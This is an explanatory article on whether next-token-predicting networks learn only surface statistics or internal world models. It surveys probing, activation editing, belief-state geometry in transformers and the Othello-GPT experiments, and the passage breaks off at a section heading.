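# Surface statistics or internal world models: what next-token predictors learn

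## The two claims and the ways of testing them

The training of a large language model begins with next-token prediction. The network receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark in text, and a single move in a game record. The network gets no separate explanation of what the sequences are about.

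Systems that began as next-token predictors now hold long conversations and write programs, and researchers disagree about what they have learned. Some think they have learned only surface statistics, which are patterns in which tokens occur near or after which others. Others think they have learned a world model, an internal representation of the states of whatever produced the sequences and of how those states change. A state is the set of facts that determines which continuations are possible, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard.

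### From tokens to probabilities

Training penalises the network according to the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An optimisation procedure averages this loss over many tokens and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define it, to lower the average.

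The network is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which weights the earlier tokens and mixes information from their vectors into the current token's vector. The vector for "it" can then include information about a door mentioned ten words earlier. Next, a block of neurons processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, typically shrinks the sum if it is negative, and adds a fixed pattern to the vector, scaled by the resulting value.

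Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with each input, so a representation of the current state of a game or a story would have to be in the activations.

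### The case for surface statistics

The oldest next-token predictors, n-gram models, count how often "The best pet is a" comes before "dog" and how often before "cat", and turn the counts into probabilities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this example to explain a view it rejects, that a large language model still does essentially the same thing on a vast scale, perhaps with some cleverer shallow rules added.

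The best-known sceptical argument is about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents they can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering its intent. A language model trains only on form. They argue that because the intents are missing from its training data, the data hold too little signal for it to learn the relation, however much text there is.

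Bender and Koller illustrate their claim with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, since it cannot connect "stick" or "bear" to any object. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear problem.

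Present chatbots answer much better about bears, so the story was a poor forecast of behaviour, but the argument behind it does not depend on the bear. In a more stripped-down version, Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs, outputs or a compiler, and then has to execute a program. They agree that the task is unfair, and argue that this is because nothing in the form of a program shows what running it does. They discuss the objection that real code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. They reply that unit tests would give a learner some partial grounding, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It is not obvious why a good enough predictor could not learn to do that by itself.

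Bender and Koller's octopus argument bears less on world models than people often assume. The octopus could in principle keep an accurate internal record of who has which coconut, and update it with every message, yet be unable to recognize a coconut. Bender and Koller allow that language models learn "some reflection of meaning". Whether that reflection includes a representation of states can't be settled by defining meaning, because it depends on what is inside the network.

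A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) went further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world". They granted that transformers take in far more context than n-gram models, which usually look at five words or fewer, but attributed the apparent coherence of the output to its human readers. They called the model a stochastic parrot, meaning a system that stitches together linguistic forms by probability and without reference to meaning. Experiments can check the claim that a language model has no model of the world inside it, but not the claim about meaning.

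### The case for world models

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, stated the most quoted version of the opposing claim in March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he argues that although a language model may look as if it merely learns statistical correlations in text, it has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text to compress those correlations really well. In his words, "This text is actually a projection of the world." He made the same argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that people's thoughts and feelings cause what they write, so a good enough predictor of the writing ends up with some understanding of those causes.

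In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) puts this in a form that is easier to examine. A story describes a world passing through a series of states, and the rules for which state can follow which come from physics or social life rather than grammar. To predict the next sentence, one can infer which states fit the text so far, run them forward, and work out what a writer would then say. Andreas suggests this may be the only reliable way. He uses an old example in which Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack, and Penny objects to buying him a top because he already has one. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, continued the dialogue fluently and on topic, but had Janet announce that she would get Jack a top. A system that kept track of who owned what would not have made this mistake, and later models do not make it.

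The argument shows that a world model would help, and that it would be very hard for a network to predict perfectly without something like one. But actual networks predict imperfectly, and could have reached their present loss with something simpler than a world model.

In 1943, long before language models, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* names Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah among the prominent researchers who believe that language models contain such a model. Many of their colleagues disagree. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand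 language in some non-trivial sense. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) remains doubtful. He counts world modelling among the capabilities that lie outside language, and concludes that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, also from 2025, the computer scientist Mitchell wrote that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still lacking. She saw some evidence for them in small transformers trained on narrow domains such as board games and mazes. But she also saw evidence that these networks relied on "bags of heuristics", collections of many narrow rules whose outputs are summed to give the answer. Each rule covers only some inputs and is sometimes wrong. She also criticized both camps because nobody has defined "world model" rigorously.

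### Why a low loss does not settle it

One might hope to decide the matter by checking how well a network predicts. A toy case shows why this fails. A lamp starts switched off. Each record lists two actions, P for pressing the switch and W for waiting, and then reports whether the lamp is on or off. Here are two predictors of the report:

- Table: PP → off, PW → on, WP → on, WW → off.
- Program: start with "off", flip at every P, report the result.

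Both give probability 1 to the right report in all four cases, so their loss on it is zero, but only the program computes the state of the lamp. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes the same point with tic-tac-toe. A look-up table of move sequences could predict every board perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that the table has a model of the game.

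Longer records do distinguish a pure table from the program. With thirty actions, the table needs more than a billion rows and cannot handle a sequence it never stored, while the program needs no changes. Success on fresh sequences therefore rules out plain memorisation, but not a bag of heuristics, which can be right on nearly all fresh sequences that resemble the training data and fail on unusual ones.

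The lamp example also shows that "it is only statistics" can describe either how a network learned or what it learned. As a claim about how it learned, the phrase is true of every next-token predictor, since training has only the frequencies in the data to go on. But a learner could also arrive at the lamp program from those frequencies, because flipping at every P is the shortest summary of them. As Sutskever put it to Patel, "Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" The phrase contradicts the world-model claim only if it means that the network learned associations between tokens and no representation of what lies behind them.

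Evidence for an internal world model can also be misleading. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough model of some parts of the world, including geography. This is why simple arithmetic on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words around it, can relate countries to their capitals. A researcher who finds such a structure in a large network may therefore have found something that was already in the data.

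### How much of a model

Mitchell quotes several definitions of "world model" from the research literature. Roughly, they say that a world model is something inside the system that represents causes in a compressed form and is efficient to use. These definitions leave much unspecified, and Li and colleagues tried to improve on them with one that experimenters can apply.

A network can be split at some layer into *f*₁, which turns the input into activations, and *f*₂, which turns the activations into the output. The network receives information about the world only through its input, α(*w*), where *w* is the state of the world and α is an observation function. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function *g*, such as a weighted sum, for which *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*) for every *w*, where φ(*w*) is a simplified description of the world that a person could understand.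 In practice the equation need only hold approximately.

This alone allows trivial cases, so they add conditions. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute φ(*w*) directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if none could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if its value determines at least some aspect of the network's output.

Their worked example is a network from 2017 that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The "world" here is the reviewer's mood, and *g* just selects that neuron.

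This notion is deliberately weak, since it requires a representation of the present state but no rules for how states change. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) require both, and still deny that a world model amounts to understanding. They borrow a thought experiment about a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. A model that tracks every domino can predict that a certain domino will stay standing when the input is 641, but it will not contain the reason, which is that 641 is prime.

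Andreas prefers to treat being a model as a matter of degree, and grades models by the questions they can be used to answer and the work they leave to the user. His examples are models of the solar system. A map shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show that and can be used to find the next eclipse. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its builder fixed the orbits. That requires a simulator that computes the forces between the bodies, which takes far more computation and setup.

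In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between a map and an orrery, and perhaps higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Grading world models this way makes some disputes easier to state. "The network has a map of the United States" and "the network can simulate traffic" are both claims about world models, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

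### Reading the state out of the activations

The most common test is to look for the state inside the network. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the state, record the activations at some layer, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the state from them. Then they test the probe on new inputs. In the lamp example, it would predict "on" or "off" from the activations after the last action. Success shows that the information is present at that layer in a form the probe can extract. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that probing produced many such findings between 2016 and 2019. They warn that the field still needs to consider carefully what can be concluded from the presence of information.

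A probe might compute the information it is meant to detect in the model. If the activations hold only a compressed copy of the moves in a game, a powerful enough probe could unpack the moves and compute the board itself. Mitchell raised this objection to the first results on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained probes to predict those. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. A linear probe, which uses just a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2 per cent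 on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because it did nearly as well on the random ones. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, it scored 92.3 on the real version and 93.0 on the random control.

This is why later work relies on linear probes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews these results and notes that linear probes tend to show a wide gap between performance on the real task and on the control, while nonlinear probes show a narrow one. Even linear probes need a baseline, however. A standard one is the same probe applied to an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random weights scramble the input without destroying the information in it, so some properties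 remain easy to extract, and Andreas reports that probes on such networks do surprisingly well. The evidence in favour of the trained network is therefore the margin by which its probe beats this baseline. Researchers can also compare the probe with trivial guesses, such as always naming the most frequent state, or with a probe on the raw input, which is in effect Li and colleagues' test of whether a model is "learned".

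A failed probe is weak evidence too. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, says in its review of probing that failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the layer probed. The information may be in another layer or in a nonlinear form. It may also be organized by categories other than the ones the researcher chose, as happened with Othello-GPT.

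### Editing the state

A network can carry information that it never uses. Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on synthetic tasks that did not require a certain property, yet probes still recovered the property with high accuracy. To test whether a state affects the output, researchers edit the network's activations during a computation and see whether the output changes as it would if the state had changed. For example, if they change the lamp's encoded state from "off" to "on", the predicted report should change to match.

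The edit is vector addition and subtraction when the probe is linear. Andreas describes subtracting the component that encodes running Google from the vector for "Sundar Pichai" and adding one that encodes running Apple. The model then generated text about Pichai at Apple, and this sometimes worked where stating the new fact in the prompt did not. But the edit was imprecise, and one continuation described him as a vice president rather than the head of the company. The edit also left the vector for "Google" unchanged, so the model would still output Pichai's name if asked who ran Google.

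A successful intervention is the best available evidence that a representation affects a model's output, but it can exaggerate the size of that effect. Andreas found that the edits had to be quite large to work, and large edits can push activations to values they never take in normal operation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a well-known case in which researchers at Anthropic held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature of the Claude 3 Sonnet model at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. This proves that changing the feature can change the model's output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the feature at normal strength.

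A null result from editing a network's activations can mislead, because many layers read from the residual stream and write to it, and a later layer may restore what an experimenter changed at an earlier one. Li and colleagues note that an effective edit may have to cover several layers. If deleting information about a property leaves performance intact, the network did not need that property. But Ravichander and colleagues caution that a drop in performance does not by itself show that the property was important. Performance may have dropped because the deletion damaged something else.

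### Coherence across histories and transfer to new tasks

The effect of further actions depends only on the current state, not on how it came about. The lamp is off after both PP and WW, so any further actions will have the same effect in both cases. A network that tracks the lamp should therefore predict the same continuations after both, and different ones after PW. A network is coherent if it treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they lead to different states. Researchers can test coherence from the outputs alone. Those who devised formal measures of it applied them to, among other things, a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan.

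Both halves of the test are necessary, since a network that makes the same prediction after every history passes the half about equal states. Two different chess positions may allow nearly the same next moves and clearly different ones only several moves later, so comparing only the next token can miss that a network confuses them, where comparing longer continuations would reveal it. The test examines only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the lamp program from a complete table. A failure shows that the network's predictions do not follow one consistent state, but the network may still have a decent representation that some cruder rule occasionally overrides.

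The remaining test, transfer, checks whether what the network learned carries over to a new task that depends on the same state, or to a slightly changed setting. Mitchell describes a system that had mastered the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels, the system's play collapsed, though a human player would hardly have noticed the change. What the system had learned was tied to particular arrangements of pixels and had little to do with paddles in general.

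Success at transfer means little if the new task shares the old one's shortcuts. Bender and Koller cite work on BERT, a 2018 language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on how many words the two had in common. It scored well below chance on a test set built to make that shortcut fail. Failure at transfer can also be inconclusive, because the new task may require a skill that knowing the state does not provide, or use a format the network has never encountered. Outside researchers often do not know what the largest language models were trained on, so a task they believe is new may be one the model has practised many times.

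## A simple random process: what perfect prediction requires a network to represent

The record of a lamp's switch tells you whether the lamp is on, but most text leaves more uncertainty. Halfway through a detective story, a reader can only assign probabilities to the suspects, and the best possible prediction of the next chapter depends on those probabilities. For a small enough random process, we can calculate such probabilities exactly and then look for them inside a network.

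The standard process for this purpose is the hidden Markov model, which has a few states that an observer never sees. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An ideal observer knows these rules and sees the tokens. The belief state is the probability this observer would assign to each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

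### Updating a belief

Each new token *x* changes the belief according to Bayes' rule:

η′(*j*) = Σᵢ η(*i*) · P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*)

Here η(*i*) is the old probability of state *i*, and P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. Dividing by P(*x*), the sum of the numerators over all *j*, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example, a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states: S₀ emits 0 and leads to S₁, S₁ emits 1 and leads to Sᵣ, and Sᵣ emits either bit with probability 1/2 and leads back to S₀.

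An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each state probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. It could have come from S₀, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, in which case the process is now in S₁. Or it could have come from Sᵣ, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case the process is now in S₀. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 for S₁ and 1/3 for S₀, so the next token is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. If it is 1, the process must have been in S₁, so the random bit comes next.

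| Tokens seen | Belief in S₀, S₁, Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

### Which histories a predictor must keep apart

The empty history and the history "0, 1" give the same odds for the next token, 1/2 each for 0 and 1. They differ on the token after that, which is certain to be 0 following "0, 1" but is 0 only half the time following the empty history. An observer who treated "0, 1" like the empty history would predict the next token equally well but the one after it worse. If the random bit came out as 0, this observer would give probability 1/3 to a 0 that was certain to follow, for a loss of 1.10 instead of zero. A predictor of whole sequences therefore has to distinguish the two histories, even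 though it predicts only one token at a time.

The histories "0, 1" and "0, 0, 1" both make it certain that the random bit is next, and every continuation has the same probability after either one. Remembering which one occurred therefore doesn't improve prediction.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, generalize this by defining two histories as equivalent if and only if they give the same distribution over futures. Grouping histories by the next token alone is only the coarsest first step towards these classes. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* stresses that the classes need not match the hidden states of the process that generated the data. The example process has three hidden states, but an observer passes through seven different beliefs about which state it is in.

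An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish two histories if they imply different probabilities for the tokens that follow, but otherwise it need not. If the lamp were red in some records and green in others, and its colour never affected a token, the predictor could ignore the colour.

We can't conclude anything definite from this principle about a predictor that is good but imperfect. Such a predictor may treat histories as the same if their futures seldom differ, and some networks trained on Othello do seem to group boards that allow the same legal moves. Limited training data may also leave out the histories that would reveal a difference. Exact next-token prediction is provably enough to recover the states of a certain kind of automaton, but exact prediction is hard to achieve.

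The principle also doesn't determine where or how a network computes the state. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only a running summary, which has to contain everything relevant to the future. A transformer can reread all the earlier tokens at every step. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

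### A fractal in the residual stream

Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each matched to one of the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's matching token with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Since any state can emit any token, no token identifies the state with certainty, and the belief keeps changing as tokens arrive. If the three states start out equally likely, their probabilities after A are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, in the order of their matching tokens. After A and then B, they are about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

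Each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A network would be unlikely to contain such an unusual shape by accident.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers on Mess3 sequences, with a context of ten tokens. They fitted a linear regression from the final layer's activations to the three probabilities. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs did about as well on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

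The fractal is not evidence that the network keeps anything beyond the next-token odds. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's beliefs and next-token odds are linear functions of each other. A linear probe therefore cannot show which of them a network represents.

Another experiment in the 2024 paper better separates beliefs from next-token odds. Its process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so many different beliefs share the same next-token odds. The layout of the activations matched the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but the next-token odds with only 0.31. (R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) The match to the beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. That makes sense, since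 the last layer only has to produce the next token and can drop information it doesn't need for that.

The theory did not require the layout to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also say they did not test whether their networks use the beliefs to do Bayesian updating.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

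Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once and can only add up what it takes from them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 get around this limit.

Each earlier token contributes a vector pointing towards the corner of the triangle that it favours, regardless of the other tokens. The attention head adds these vectors together, weighting the token *n* places back in proportion to (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, where *x* is the probability of moving to any one of the other states. With *x* at 0.15, the relative weights are about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 for the three preceding tokens. Older tokens count for less because the process has probably changed state since then.

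The sum only approximates the correct beliefs, because it treats each token as separate evidence while Bayes' rule combines them. Plotting the sum for all histories gives a fractal visibly different from the one the correct beliefs form. The block of neurons after the attention step then stretches and compresses this fractal until it resembles the correct one.

This account can be tested on processes where *x* is above 1/3. There, 1 − 3*x* is negative, so the contributions of successive tokens should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be enough. Networks with one head did perform worse on such processes and represented the beliefs incompletely. In networks with two heads, one head added and the other subtracted, and the predicted pattern appeared. The formula fits less well when tokens are very informative about the state. Piotrowski and colleagues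 also describe what the neurons achieve but do not explain how.

### Walkers on a grid

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a similar mechanism produces something closer to a map. A walker takes 20 random steps on a square grid and must finish at a set point. The network is given up to eight moves (left, right, up or down) and predicts the next one. The rest of the walk depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps taken, not on the order of the earlier moves.

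In one version, obstacles surround three positions so that the walker can only go up or down from any of them, with equal odds. One of the three is the finishing point, so the odds for later steps differ between them. The trained transformers represented the three positions differently, which a network that represented only next-step odds would not do. Just after attention, the residual stream encoded the two coordinates, each divided by the time, and the logarithm of the time. These three numbers accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations there. Later layers computed the next-step odds from them.

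The attention head averages the vectors for all the moves so far, giving each roughly equal weight. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so opposite moves cancel and the average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps.

The study attributes this map to how easily attention computes averages, rather than to the need to predict distant steps. Averaging gives the network the position with almost no extra computation, whether or not prediction requires it. Sixty recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss on the same data. A probe could recover position and time from them too, but these were mixed with other information, and no stage of the computation isolated the map. So perfect prediction can determine which distinctions a network must be able to make, while their layout depends on the architecture. The study did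 not test the networks under changed conditions, so its results don't show whether the map would help with a new task.

### Hidden cards

An observer who counts the moves can know everything about the grid except, in one version, the choice of finishing point, whereas in poker the most important facts are hidden. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network the size of the small GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The training differed slightly from ordinary next-token prediction, because they removed some tokens from each record and scored the network only on filling them in.

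A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair, with about 80 per cent accuracy, and a nonlinear probe did so with about 98 per cent. This is weak evidence of a world model, because the rank follows from cards that appear in the record, and a nonlinear probe can do some of the combining itself. The information was also clearest in the earliest layers, where one would expect the raw cards to be easiest to find.

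The more interesting target was a player's chance of winning when the other players' cards are hidden. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, accounting for about a third of the variation. The network evidently carries some information about the strength of a hand under uncertainty. But the chance of winning is a single number, while the belief state in poker assigns a probability to every combination of hidden cards. Kamel and colleagues leave extracting that belief state to future work, and they report no edits to the network's activations.

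### Networks that predict imperfectly

Mess3 is simple enough to show what happens as a network approaches perfect prediction. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on it for ten million steps, ten times as long as in the 2024 study. As the loss fell towards its minimum, the beliefs became steadily easier to read out. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the readout error eventually began to rise, then started to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a nearby representation that it could express.

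A network may also represent a simplified state for a time. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes and merged their outputs into a single token from a set of 432. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as having parts. The trained network used about 11 dimensions, close to the 10 needed for five separate beliefs and far fewer than the 242 needed for a joint belief about all five processes.

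The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot know which tokens are noise, and a noisy token is uninformative about all five processes, so beliefs about the five processes come to depend on one another, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training. When there was a lot of noise, the representations later expanded and recovered some of the lost information. An imperfect predictor can thus have a real but oversimplified model that treats dependent parts of the world as independent.

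### Belief states in language models

All of these networks were trained on the process they were tested on. Balcells and colleagues instead took six pretrained language models, the largest with nine billion parameters, and prompted them with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these processes were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while R² was very low when the beliefs were shuffled. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the exact next-token probabilities could.

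The researchers also edited the activations at the last ten positions to install the belief that a different history would have produced. The models' predictions shifted towards what the new belief implied, and installing a random belief had no such effect. But changing a belief usually changes the next-token odds too, and those odds alone could explain the shift. The researchers also changed only the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next token's odds, which in the small example is the difference between having seen nothing and having seen "0, 1". That change carried through to later layers, but whether it affects later predictions is unresolved.

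The models' predictions were also less impressive than their activations. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to prose than strings of letters. A language model wrote the text while a hidden variable with eight values, moving step by step around a ring, nudged the model's activations in one of eight directions. A probe recovered the correct belief about the variable from a small transformer trained from scratch on this text, with an R² of 0.49. For a control network trained on text in which the variable jumped between values at random, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising the current value from its traces in the text, and only the remaining 0.08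 or so could reflect knowledge of how the variable moves.

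## Othello: reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, unlike poker, the moves so far determine the position exactly, so an ideal observer needs no probabilities to describe it. But deriving the position from the moves takes some work, and there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Since 2022 Othello has been the standard test of whether a next-token predictor represents the world behind its data.

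### The rules

Two players, Black and White, place discs on a board of 64 squares, with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must put a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player without a legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Whoever has more discs wins.

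Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has only the disc on E4 left and can legally reply at C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C4, the black disc on D4 lies between white discs on C4 and E4, so it turns white.

The record of this game so far is "C5, C4", which lists squares but not colours or flips. Discs never leave the board, so the occupied squares are simply those in the list plus the four in the centre. The colours are harder to work out. If Black now plays E3, D4 turns black again because it lies on the diagonal between E3 and C5. If White had played C6 instead of C4, the same move by Black would not have flipped D4. A weighted sum cannot represent this dependence, because each move contributes the same amount whatever the other moves were. A disc can also flip many times, and its final colour, like the state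 of the lamp, depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even. The board is therefore a nonlinear function of the move list.

### A network that never sees a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input marked C4 and C5 as neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 human championship games.

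Random play contains no strategy to imitate. The best possible prediction divides all the probability equally among the legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on the board position.

On games outside the training data, the synthetic network's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers also trained a network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Some boards from the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, and it had never encountered those games' move lists. It therefore can't have been looking up stored games, though it might still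 have been using a collection of heuristics.

### Finding the board in the activations

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at its best layer. A probe that always output "empty" would get 47 per cent of squares wrong.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
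| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. The nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, recovered nearly the whole board from the network trained on synthetic games.

Mitchell's objection that such a probe might compute the board itself from a record of the moves applies here. Probing the random network tests this, and on that network the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one. The test doesn't rule out a weaker version of the objection, that the trained network might have stored simpler facts from which the probe worked out the board.

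### Editing one disc

To find out whether the network uses the board, the researchers changed one square at a time:

1. The network processes a partial game, and the probe reports its board, with, say, a white disc on E6.
2. The researchers pick a new state for that square, such as black, and work out which moves would be legal on the altered board.
3. After the fourth layer, they adjust the activations at the latest move by gradient descent. When a probe is trained, its weights change until its answers fit the activations. Here the weights stay fixed, and the activations change in small steps until the probe reports a black disc.
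4. The next layer runs. It also takes in information from earlier positions, which still reflects the old board, and it may turn the disc white again. The researchers therefore repeat the edit after this layer and every later one.
5. The network gives its probabilities. If *N* moves are legal on the altered board, the researchers take the *N* most probable moves and count the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones missing from them.

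After the edit, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases in which the altered board could arise in a real game, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They averaged 0.06 errors, down from 2.59, over another 1,000 cases in which no sequence of legal moves could produce the altered board.

The impossible boards are the stronger evidence. No training game could have contained the moves that follow them, so there would have been no similar move lists for the network to match against the current one. The later layers must be computing legal moves from something very like the board that the probe decodes. The experiment does not show how the earlier layers compute that board, or whether they use general rules or many local ones.

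Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which discs a predicted move depended on. In the synthetic network, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a line, only the one next to the new disc mattered. This follows from the rules, because if Black's new disc is followed by two white discs and then a black one, turning the second white disc black still leaves one trapped, and the move stays legal. In the championship network, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect of a network that imitates players trying to win.

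### "Mine" and "yours"

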